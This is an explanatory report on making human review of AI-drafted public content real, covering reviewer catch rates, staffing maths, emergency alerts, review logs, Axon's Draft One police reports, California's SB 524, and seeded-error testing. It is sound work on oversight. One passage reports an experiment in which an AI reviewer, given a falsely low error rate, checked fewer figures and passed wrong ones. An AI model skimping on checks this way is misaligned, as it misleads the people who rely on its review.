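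Rather than removing human oversight, Green proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a high-stakes decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the case before the agency used the algorithm. Public approval of every tool that writes leaflets would be excessive, but it is reasonable to require evidence for ordinary content too. An office can provide it fairly cheaply by testing its reviewers on drafts with known errors before it promises human review.

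Much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and predates current chatbots. He accepts that it is an open empirical question how far oversight could improve with better design. Researchers have since tested some possible improvements.

### What raises the catch rate

When a draft links every claim to its source, the reviewer doesn't have to search for the sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind, CORA, with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

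The links helped less when CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases in which the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave the wrong one. The physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no source seemed to support CORA, but in only eight of 23 (about 35%) when at least one did. They had all recorded their own answer beforehand, so forming an independent view did not protect them from being misled by a convincing citation.

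These last numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the convincing citations at random, so the questions with a misleading source may have been harder. The physicians also saw the answers and the sources together, so the study can't show that the links alone improved accuracy. The physicians rated only 61% of the individual sources as supporting the answer they accompanied, which is a good reason to read the cited passage as well as check that the link works.

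A model's explanation is a poor substitute for a source. A reviewer can independently check a source, such as a passage on CDC's website, but the model's explanation may repeat its mistake more persuasively. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the influence of its biased answers either.

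Links also don't show what a draft has left out. Every sentence in the shortened flu sheet could link correctly to the original page, and the condition about fever medicine would still be missing. To find it, the reviewer has to work from the source to the draft. A checklist can require this by asking for every number, date, exception and affected group in the source, and where each appears in the draft, whereas the single question "Is the content accurate?" doesn't require any comparison. The more detailed checklist works like the preliminary decision that Green describes, particularly if the reviewer fills in the source column before opening the draft.

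A second reader helps to the extent that the two readers miss different things. If each catches 70% of flawed drafts and their misses are independent, both will miss 9% (30% of 30%), so together they catch 91%. On the same assumption, two reviewers like the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, who would each catch 33%, would together catch only about 56%. Real readers' misses are rarely independent, because they see the same fluent draft and may lack the same knowledge, and the second may read less carefully knowing that a trusted colleague has approved the text. In the worst case, the second reader misses everything the first one missed and the catch rate doesn't change. An agency can make overlap less likely by having one reader compare the draft with its sources and the other check the translation or the map, and by not telling the second reader what the first concluded.

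Automated checks can also direct a reviewer's attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy, plus a score and a traffic-light color for each recommendation. Each score was the average of scores from three models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

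That gain is useful but uncertain, and the trial can't show whether the general figure or the traffic light produced it. The physicians still made the final judgment, unlike an employee who clicks "approve" because a tick is green. If all three models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a false statement, and the reviewer will have one more reason to trust it. An office that uses such a tool should have people fully check some of the green items too.

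Simpler software can compare a draft with its source and list every number, date and web address that differs. Its accuracy doesn't drop over a long session or when mistakes are rare. It would flag "48 hours" in the flu sheet but wouldn't detect the missing words about fever medicine, so a person would still have to read the original page.

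## The staff and time that real review needs

Comparing a draft with its source takes staff time on every item. An office can work out how many reviewers it needs from three figures:

reviewers per day = words per day ÷ words checked per hour ÷ checking hours per person

Most agencies could find their daily word count and working hours quickly. The checking speed is harder, because published speeds describe quite different jobs.

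### How fast people read, check and revise

Reading is the quickest of these jobs. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 14,000 an hour. At that rate, a 500-word flu sheet takes about two minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after 30 seconds can't have read it properly.

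Checking facts is far slower. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators judged claims that AI models had made when answering questions about misleading posts in Japan. Each judgment took about three minutes, even though the researchers had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim. An average answer contained 11.3 claims, so one annotator needed about 34 minutes to check it. Two older studies found similar speeds. Annotators for *FEVEROUS* (2021) took an average of 165 seconds to check a claim against Wikipedia, and the experts in *Scrutinizer* (2020) checked about seven claims by hand in 20 minutes.

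Checking a draft takes much longer when the reviewer has no source to start from. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a fully focused annotator needed more than four hours to check a document of about 400 words, and most of that time went to finding evidence. The annotator also had to add labels that only researchers need, so a communications office would be faster. But if the office lets staff generate drafts without a source page, its reviewers still have to find the evidence themselves, which is the slowest part of the work.

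The time needed to review a translation depends on whether the reviewer is the first or the second person to work on the text. A post-editor corrects a machine translation against the original, and a reviser then goes over the corrected text. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analyzed 90 million words handled by 879 linguists for one company. In the middle half of jobs, post-editors got through 530 to 1,440 words an hour, and revisers of post-edited text 1,990 to 5,540. Most of the texts were marketing material, and the software didn't count pauses of more than two minutes, so these figures leave out longer research.

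Speed also varies with the language and the person. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a study of banking and finance texts, post-editors produced 934 words an hour in French and 495 in Italian. Terribile cites a small experiment in which professional linguists revised a technical text at 1,752 words an hour and experts in the subject at 1,116.

Reviewers can also be fast because they accept more of the text unchanged. On average, revision at the company was 38% faster after post-editing than after human translation, although the same quality standard applied to both. Terribile suggests that some revisers may have taken less care with post-edited text, but the data can't show whether this is why revision was faster. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators who left more of the machine's sentences unchanged gained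 more speed.

### An invented office

Suppose a health department publishes 60 items a day of 500 words each. Each reviewer checks 2,000 words an hour and has five hours a day for checking after meetings, breaks and questions to colleagues. The department and the figures are invented.

At 2,000 words an hour, the 30,000 words take 15 hours to check. Each reviewer checks for five hours a day, so the department needs three reviewers a day, or 21 shifts over a seven-day week. At five shifts per person, that makes 4.2 full-time posts, and cover for holidays, illness and training brings it to about five.

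Now the department has AI translate everything into five more languages. If the translations are as long as the English, they add 150,000 words a day, and reviewing them takes another 75 hours and 15 more reviewers. The new reviewers can't cover for one another as easily as the first three, since a Spanish reviewer can't fill in for a Vietnamese reviewer who is ill.

| Content | Words checked per hour | Hours per day | Reviewers per day | Posts for seven-day cover |
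|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,000 | 15 | 3 | About 5 |
| English | 1,000 | 30 | 6 | About 10 |
| Five translations | 2,000 | 75 | 15 | About 25 |
| Five translations | 1,000 | 150 | 30 | About 50 |

The slower speed, 1,000 words an hour, may well be more realistic. At 2,000 words an hour, each English item gets 15 minutes, enough to check five claims at three minutes each. An item with ten claims that a reader might act on needs 30 minutes, which means working at the slower speed. Researchers divide text into much smaller claims, and *Factcheck-Bench* found roughly one for every ten words. At that density, a 500-word item would take two and a half hours, and the English alone would need 30 reviewers. An agency reviewer can work faster because they can often check many claims against one source page.

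The figure for translations is optimistic too. It is based on a speed of 2,000 words an hour, which is near the bottom of Terribile's range for revision, but those revisers were reading text that someone else had already corrected. If the department's reviewers receive raw machine output, they would have to post-edit it at 530 to 1,440 words an hour, which would take 104 to 283 hours a day, or 21 to 57 people. The Open Knowledge Association's translators averaged about nine hours per Wikipedia article.

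### What the division leaves out

The formula treats every reviewer as able to check every item, but someone who knows the flu guidance may know little about food safety. One translator wrote in *Poll*, a discussion on the forum ProZ.com, that they often post-edit 1,500 to 2,500 words an hour in their own specialism but sometimes only 400 to 700 outside it. That is one person's estimate, but a department that assigns items to whoever is free is likely to get slower work or worse checking. Translation reviewers need to know the subject and both languages, and there may be few such people to hire.

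Reviewers also need the authority to refuse an item and the freedom to spend 40 minutes on one that looks wrong without being penalized. If they have to ask a manager before each refusal, the calculation should include the manager's hours. PublicSource, a small news outlet that fact-checks every story, accepts that this delays publication "from hours to days". An office that counts the posts each reviewer clears, but not the errors they find, gives reviewers a reason to avoid such delays.

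The biggest omission is that work doesn't arrive evenly, so an office with exactly enough reviewers for an average day has too few. Suppose a heat wave doubles the department's English output to 120 items for one day. Three reviewers can check 60, which leaves 60 unchecked. Each day after that brings another 60 items, which take all the reviewers' time, so the backlog never shrinks. With a fourth reviewer, the department could check 80 items a day and clear the backlog two days after the heat wave.

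If nobody adds staff, reviewers can still clear the queue quickly by spending less time on each item. Three reviewers have 900 minutes between them, so they can approve all 120 items on the day by spending seven and a half minutes on each. At 400 items, they would have just over two minutes for each, about enough to read the text once without comparing it with anything. The review would then have become a sign-off, although nobody had decided to abolish it. The software would still record an approval for every item, and the manager would see output rise.

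*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes how skipped checks can look like saved time. In its example, two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief. One spends 34 minutes on it and corrects two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks more efficient if only those minutes are counted, because other people will have to deal with the errors later. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the actual rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how much less a tired employee would check.

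### Emergency alerts

Emergency alerts are short, and delay can be deadly. According to Hawes (2025), in *Local Officials Have a Powerful Tool to Warn Residents of Emergencies*, the California congressman Kevin Mullin found cases in which confusing, late or unsent alerts had terrible consequences. Word count is almost useless for estimating how long an alert takes to review. At 2,000 words an hour, a 40-word flood alert would take just over a minute, but a reviewer may need longer than that just to reach someone who can confirm which streets are flooding.

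Many small offices would struggle even to have a reviewer present. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time posts, even if no emergency occurs.

In October 2026, the news site Grist reported on how emergency managers, the officials who run disaster response, use AI. After Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a local manager asked a chatbot to help him draw attention to the risk in his county, then published an inaccurate graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten Alabama. Most emergency agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but experts told Grist that many employees use it anyway, some through personal accounts. An agency can't arrange suitable review for a tool if it doesn't know its staff are using it.

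There is also a serious case for AI drafts, because people often write poor alerts. Before a mudslide in Montecito, California, Santa Barbara County told people in a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left at once, and the mudslide killed 23 people. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, thinks AI would probably do a better job than an official who sent one alert 15 years ago and now has a chemical plume approaching and the phone ringing.

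Grist also had software from EM1, a startup, rewrite a real alert from a New Mexico county about flooding on the San Juan River. The original misspelled "breached" and didn't say who was sending it or who had to leave. The new version was clearer. It named the county, told people to go to higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through floodwater. It left blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates, which only someone with local information could fill in. The original also seemed to say that McGee Park was open to RVs as well as to people and pets, but the new version mentioned only people and pets. A reviewer impressed by the better wording could easily miss the omission.

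EM1's executives say the model already beats almost any human emergency manager, but that claim rests on the company's own tests. EM1 trained the model using the work of Jeannette Sutton, the researcher who demonstrated the rewrite. None of the company's roughly 100 public customers uses the model to automate extreme weather alerts yet.

Dale has drafted practice alerts with AI and would let a chatbot write a real one, but he would want to keep control over sending it. That control is necessary, but the manager who published the hurricane graphic presumably had it too. Dale, a former meteorologist, could probably have spotted the problem. Grist's experts warn that an inexperienced manager in a hurry won't know how to judge a model's output. Offices with such managers may get the most help from AI drafting but be the least able to review the drafts.

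Such an office can reduce the problem by settling the wording before the emergency. The official on duty then has to confirm only the place, the time and the action, and can read them back by phone to a neighboring county or a forecaster. Several counties could share one experienced reviewer on call. Review of translations is harder to arrange. In *CrisiLangs* (2026), a study of AI-generated warnings in five languages, one native speaker per language compared the drafts. A county that wanted similar checks at night would need five people on call.

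### Four ways to need fewer hours

#### Full review for high-risk items only

The simplest saving is to spend the time where an error would do the most harm. Lijo offers a way to calculate this by treating checking as a search. Suppose an error takes *k* minutes on average to find if it is there, *R* minutes to repair, and *c* minutes of somebody's time to deal with if it gets out. Checking is worthwhile only if the draft error rate is above this threshold:

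threshold = *k* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

When the draft error rate is above the threshold, the best checking time is *k* × ln(draft error rate ÷ threshold), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses five minutes to find an error, ten minutes to repair it and a draft error rate of 5%. The types of content are invented examples.

| Type of content | Cost of an error that gets out | Threshold | Best checking time |
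|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic's opening hours | 60 minutes | 10% | None |
| How to apply for a permit | 600 minutes | 0.85% | About 9 minutes |
| A dosing chart | 6,000 minutes | 0.08% | About 20 minutes |

The model assumes at most one important error per draft, and minutes are a poor measure of an illness. It is also easy to misuse. If the department counted only the hour it spends correcting a web page and ignored the harm to patients, it would conclude from the formula that it shouldn't check the dosing chart. The department can't simply assume a low draft error rate either. Lijo calculates that an office would need to audit 352 clean drafts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%.

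An agency that grades review by risk can no longer promise expert review "in every case". It could say, "A subject expert checks all health and safety advice against its source before we publish it. Staff give other posts only a quick read." It should sort posts by content instead of format, because a short post about a vaccination clinic may also say who should get the vaccine. Under the EU's rules, items that get only a quick read may need an AI label.

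#### Templates approved in advance

Templates let experts and translators do most of their work once. *Alerting Authorities*, a page from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes a tool that drafts 90- and 360-character alerts from details an official enters. In 2024, the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; Regarding the Emergency Alert System* proposed that mobile phone companies support a set of alerts translated in advance into 13 languages and American Sign Language. A county could then send one of these alerts at night without finding a translator.

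Templates suit foreseeable events, but someone still has to check the details that go into the blanks. If an official does this before each release, the agency can promise that experts approved the wording and that a person confirmed the details. If software fills in the blanks without that check, the agency can promise only that experts approved the wording.

Staff can also prepare facts in advance. Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* explains how the British fact-checking charity checks live political events with at least four people, sometimes ten, and a long document of claims they have already checked. An agency could keep a similar file of approved statements on flu or heat. If someone kept it current, the file would speed up later reviews without changing the promise of human review.

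#### Automated checks first

The best result for software comes from *Scrutinizer*, where experts checked about 23 claims in 20 minutes with a tool, compared with seven by hand. The study had only seven participants, and the tool was for claims that people could check against data. Highlighting suspicious passages in translations has worked less well. In *QE4PE* (2025), no type of highlighting made post-editors consistently faster, and two thirds of those with highlights took up to twice as long on biomedical texts.

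False alarms are one reason such tools may save little time. Suppose 2% of drafts are flawed, and a tool flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it would flag 18 flawed ones and 98 sound ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools for checking citations and found them useful mainly where errors are common or where people filter out the false alarms.

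If a person still compares every draft with its source, the agency can keep its promise of human review. If people look only at flagged drafts, the agency should say that software screens every draft and staff review the ones it flags. In the example, reviewing only flagged drafts would let two flawed drafts go out without anyone looking at them.

#### Publishing less

An agency that publishes less can promise the same review as before and is more likely to carry it out. If the invented department published 20 items a day in all six languages instead of 60, it would need six reviewers instead of 18. This is usually fairer than keeping all 60 items and dropping the translations. Dropping them would save 75 hours a day instead of 60, but some residents would have nothing they can read. Publishing less also means some useful posts never appear. An office should first cut posts that repeat information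 already on a page, since AI makes it very easy to produce ten versions of the same advice.

### Does full review cancel the time that AI saves?

Review uses up some of the time that AI saves. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* on an Australian government trial of Microsoft's Copilot say that verifying and editing its output "negated some of the efficiency savings". Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year* reports that Copilot saved civil servants in a British trial an average of 26 minutes a day, with the largest savings in content creation. At the invented department's faster speed, checking two items takes 30 minutes. The drafter may save 26 minutes while a colleague spends 30 checking, so a survey that asks only drafters would miss the time spent checking.

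Lijo gives a starker example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviewed every GPT-5 output and redid the failures, the speedup was between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Newer models should fail less often, but Lijo calculates that review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had never failed.

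A gain of that size would still be worth having. Suppose writers at the invented department need an hour per item, or 60 hours a day. With AI, each item takes five minutes to prompt and 15 to review, for a total of 20 hours. The department saves time as long as review takes less than 55 minutes per item, a pace of about 550 words an hour. AI saves even more time if the department already reviewed its human drafts. Part of the review time also replaces work the writer used to do, such as reading the flu guidance before writing a flu sheet.

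The saving disappears if the department uses it to produce more. Adding the five translations brings the total to 95 hours a day, compared with the 60 it started with. The public gets more content, but a manager who has already cut staff because "AI saves time" won't have the people to review it.

Some content will take longer to review thoroughly than to write without AI. The office should have an expert write that content, because using AI would save time only if the office skipped the thorough review.

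## Records and tests that show review took place

A reviewer who spends two minutes on an item and one who spends half an hour leave the same approval in the publishing software. An agency needs a fuller record to tell the two apart. It also needs tests, because even a complete record of careful work doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed.

### What a review log should record

A review log records who reviewed which version of an item, when, and what they changed, approved or refused. The EU's code of practice doesn't require a log for each text, so an agency has to choose the fields itself. The table lists eight suggested fields.

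| Field | What it helps to prove | How habit or design can make it worthless |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, before any edits | What the reviewer had to catch | The software keeps only the last of several drafts, or a version someone has already tidied |
| Model and prompt | Which source and instructions produced the draft | Staff paste in text from a personal chatbot account and leave the field blank |
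| Final version | That the reviewer approved the words the public received | Someone edits the page after approval without creating a new version |
| Differences between draft and final version | That someone changed the draft, and how | Staff swap a few synonyms to look busy |
| Reviewer's name and role | That a qualified person did the review | Colleagues share a login, or the software enters the manager's name by default |
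| Times opened and approved | That review came before release and was long enough to be possible | A reviewer opens 20 items at once and approves them all after lunch |
| Sources checked | That the reviewer compared the item with something | The software copies the link from the prompt, or the reviewer ticks a box out of habit |
| Refusals and reasons | That reviewers can stop an item | Staff quietly delete bad drafts or settle problems by phone |

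A useful entry for the flu sheet would show that an officer generated the draft from the current flu page at 10:02. It would then show that a named flu specialist opened the draft at 10:10, listed the source passage on fever, restored the words "without fever-reducing medicine", and approved the sheet at 10:24. The published text would match the approved text. The restored words are the best evidence of review, because the specialist could hardly have added them without knowing what the source said.

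When a draft is good, the reviewer has nothing to correct, so many accurate log entries will show little evidence of review. The office can ask reviewers to note the source passage for each number, date and exception, which leaves some evidence even when the draft is right. Software can fill in most of the other fields. It should also keep the old entry when someone corrects the log, because a record that a manager can rewrite is weak evidence in a dispute.

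### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

AI-written police reports show why it is important to keep the first draft. They carry the same promise as AI-generated public content, that a person checks what the machine wrote. But a police report concerns particular people, and its main readers are prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges rather than the public. The officer who reviews it was also usually at the scene and can compare the draft with memory, which a flu specialist can't do with a fact sheet.

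Draft One, sold by the police technology company Axon, transcribes body-camera audio and uses a language model to write a narrative from the transcript. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident and can add details by voice or keyboard. The draft has bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information. After editing, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report "in detail", then submits the report or copies it into another records system.

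The drafts can contain serious mistakes. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, recount a case from Australia in which Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who reviewed the footage said the woman had stated there were no threats. Police caught the error while testing the tool on a past case. If a false sentence like this ends up in a signed report and nobody has kept the draft, a lawyer who finds it can't tell whether the software or the officer wrote it.

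The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, examined Axon's manuals along with police emails, policies and software settings. It found in 2025 that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, saved neither the first draft nor later versions, and that the text disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgment, but very little else.

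Some departments couldn't count their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, puts a disclosure in each AI-assisted report, so it could search for "Draft One". It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their reports, Axon, which sells the software, exported the list from its own internal tracking.

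Axon's senior product manager for generative AI had said at a roundtable that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and attorneys. In its reply to EFF's findings, quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report. It added that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which departments have long saved only the final, approved report.

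For anyone trying to verify review, EFF has the better argument. The final report shows what the officer accepted, but without the AI draft nobody can tell what there was to correct. Axon is right that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every unfinished paragraph, but EFF answers that Draft One adds a second author to what would otherwise be the officer's own writing.

### What California's SB 524 requires

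California responded with SB 524, which the governor signed on October 10, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *SB 524*, a law firm's summary. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires every law enforcement agency to maintain a policy on official reports written fully or partly with AI. Each such report must name the AI programs used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are "true and correct".

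The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video and audio footage used to create the report.

SB 524 covers about half of the log described above, because an outsider with the draft and the signed report could work out the differences. It doesn't require a record of the prompt, the times of review or abandoned drafts. The required records wouldn't show that an officer had signed 20 seconds after the draft appeared. The audit trail must show which footage the software used, but not whether the officer watched it. The new section of the Penal Code also sets no penalty of its own.

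Draft One, as EFF had described it, couldn't meet the rule on first drafts. Axon then announced a retention feature for December 2025. The guide, revised in May 2026, describes the feature as off by default so that departments don't store drafts before updating their policies. A California department that uses Draft One with the feature off would break the law unless it saved the first drafts some other way. The feature keeps the unedited draft but not the edited versions between that draft and the signed report.

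Three other details in the guide matter to anyone who relies on these records:

- One setting deletes saved drafts when the department deletes the recordings behind them. Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than recordings. A department that overlooks the warning could comply with SB 524 this year and lose the drafts later.
- Draft One doesn't store the details that an officer dictates or types before generating the draft. The trail shows only whether the officer supplied any. If a false statement came from the officer's own note, it would appear in the saved draft as the AI's work.
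- New user roles can't view recordings by default, although people in those roles can read transcripts and use Draft One. Unless an administrator changes this, they can't compare the draft with the footage.

Police departments are still working out how to handle AI-written reports. In October 2025, a Fresno police spokesman said that Draft One already produced the disclosure, the signed acknowledgment and the audit trail, and that the department was working with Axon on preservation, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). In December 2025, San Diego's police banned the use of unapproved AI tools to write reports. By July 31, 2026, the department was asking companies about AI report-writing tools, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). Los Angeles has a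 $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool, and its police department says officers will have to review their reports before submitting them.

These plans and policies don't show how often officers correct the drafts. Departments that save the drafts can now find out by comparing them with the signed reports. For administrative documents, which SB 524 doesn't cover, the state's police standards commission has published a model policy under which human review is only "encouraged".

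Two Arizona decisions show that a signature may not be enough for a court that doesn't have the AI's draft. In a domestic disturbance case, the officer's report included Axon's acknowledgment of detailed review. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. In a drunk-driving case involving a different tool, he released the suspect because he couldn't tell whether an AI had written the factual allegations. Other judges may decide differently, but saved drafts would have answered much of his question about the AI's role.

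### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that an office deliberately places in the review queue to test whether reviewers find it. The office removes it before release. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. Their software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the item was fake, and it records every hit and miss.

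Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software put fake items in 2.9% of the bag images. The screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted items can measure how well screeners detect real ones, although an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another. The fake items may also improve detection by making targets less rare.

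Draft One has a crude version of this test. A department can have the software insert absurd sentences into drafts, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't submit the report without deleting them. Deleting them shows that somebody skimmed the text, but that person could easily miss a threat that nobody made, or "48 hours" where the flu guidance has "24 hours".

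Seeded errors have to resemble real ones if the test is to measure the catch rate. The best source is the mistakes reviewers corrected in earlier AI drafts, which is another reason to save those drafts. The office should also add errors that readers or auditors found after publication, because otherwise the test contains only the kinds of mistake reviewers already know how to catch.

The test images that airports use to check baggage screeners are not always realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. After adjustment for how the images were chosen, about 34% showed a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Reviewers of text could similarly learn to recognize seeded errors by how they arrive, for example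 if they always came on a Friday from the same colleague.

#### Why 18 out of 20 is weak evidence

Suppose reviewers find 18 of 20 errors planted to test them. Their measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The interval is wide because chance has a large effect in a test with only 20 errors. Reviewers who catch only 70% of errors on average would still find at least 18 of 20 in about 3.5% of such tests.

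A department can test its reviewers by planting errors in drafts and counting how many they find. If they find 18 of 20, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. If 50 of the department's 1,000 drafts contain a material error, reviewers at the bottom of that interval would miss about 16 of them, while reviewers at the top would probably miss one or none. Finding 180 of 200 planted errors also gives 90%, but narrows the interval to about 85% to 94%. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

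Scoring one person takes many tests too. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the average hit rate was below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is measurement error. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Their formula for the reliability of a longer test is

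new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of the original test and *k* is how many times longer the new one is. Starting from 100 tests and 0.7, a reviewer would need about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

If the hypothetical department seeded 3% of its 60 daily items, it would plant about two errors a day and need about 100 days to collect 200 results for the whole office. If the same three people did all the reviewing, each would face only about 20 seeded errors a month. The 200 results can teach the department something about its process, but if a manager ranked reviewers after a month, the differences between them would mostly be due to chance.

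The office should also count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every seeded error by sending back every draft, which would delay posts that had nothing wrong with them.

#### Keeping seeded errors away from the public

At the airport, the fake weapon exists only on the screen, and after reporting it the screener examines the same bag again without it. An office can do the same by putting the error in a duplicate of the draft, holding the real draft back, and recording the reviewer's decision on the duplicate. The software then reveals the test, deletes the duplicate, and gives the reviewer the real draft for an ordinary review.

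The reviewer has to decide before the software warns of a mistake. If a warning blocks an approval and the reviewer then goes back to fix the mistake, the office will count it as one the reviewer caught, even though the reviewer missed it.

The publishing software should block any item marked as a test. Copying and pasting can strip the mark, so the software should also search outgoing text for the seeded sentences. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the test items and confirm at the end of each day that they are all gone. An office needs more than one barrier because software safeguards can fail. According to EFF, Axon told the Frederick police about a bug that had allowed officers to get around Draft One's safeguards at least three times. Emergency alerts are too risky for this method, so an office should test the people who review them in exercises on a separate system.

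### Two readers and the errors neither found

Seeded errors test reviewers on mistakes the office already knows about. To estimate how many other mistakes the drafts contain, the office can use independent double reading, in which two people check the same batch without seeing each other's notes and a third compares their lists.

Suppose the first reader finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 12 on both lists. Together they have found 23 different errors (20 + 15 − 12). The second reader found 12 of the first reader's 20, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors in the batch, then her 15 errors imply a total of 25:

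estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

By this estimate, the pair caught 92% of the errors and missed two. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many marked fish are in a second.

The calculation assumes that both readers saw the same unchanged text and that every error they listed is real. The person comparing the lists must also match the errors correctly, which takes judgment when one reader writes "wrong date" and the other writes "deadline unclear". Small changes in the number of shared errors affect the estimate, which rises to about 27 with 11 shared errors and falls to about 23 with 13.

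The most doubtful assumption is that the readers miss errors independently. Suppose the batch also contains ten omissions that neither reader notices because both checked only the sentences on the page. The counts are still 20, 15 and 12, so the formula still gives 25. But the batch has 35 errors, and the pair caught about 66% of them. Shared blind spots always lower the estimate, so an office should usually treat it as a minimum.

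Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If one reader concentrates on figures and the other on the translation, they might find only three errors in common, and the formula would give a total of 100. Giving two readers different jobs, as advised earlier, helps catch more errors, but for this estimate both have to check everything.

Seeded errors can help expose a blind spot that two readers share. If each reader catches 80% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about 4% of them (20% of 20%). If both miss the same 15%, they probably share a weakness. The office could then add a reader with a different background, such as a nurse who answers patients' questions about flu.

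### Edit rates and review times

Managers may prefer an easier measure, such as the share of words that reviewers change. A low edit rate may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them, and a high one may mean that the drafts are poor or that reviewers are polishing the style but missing errors such as a wrong dosage. Seeded errors help to distinguish these cases. If reviewers change little but catch nine in ten seeded errors, the drafts are probably good, but if they change little and catch only four in ten, they aren't reading closely enough.

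Requiring a minimum number of edits makes edits a worse measure of review. Police departments can set Draft One to require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before submitting a report. Moved and deleted words count as changed. At the 10% threshold, an officer with a 400-word draft can meet the requirement by moving a 40-word paragraph, without correcting anything. An officer whose draft is already accurate has to make needless changes, any of which could introduce a mistake.

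Sorting edits by kind is more useful than counting them, because a restored condition or a corrected date is better evidence of review than 50 new commas. An Axon document on edit analysis (2025) describes how the company uses language models to summarize officers' edits and remove personal details, then keeps the results indefinitely. An agency that saves its drafts could do this kind of analysis itself, with a person checking a sample of the summaries.

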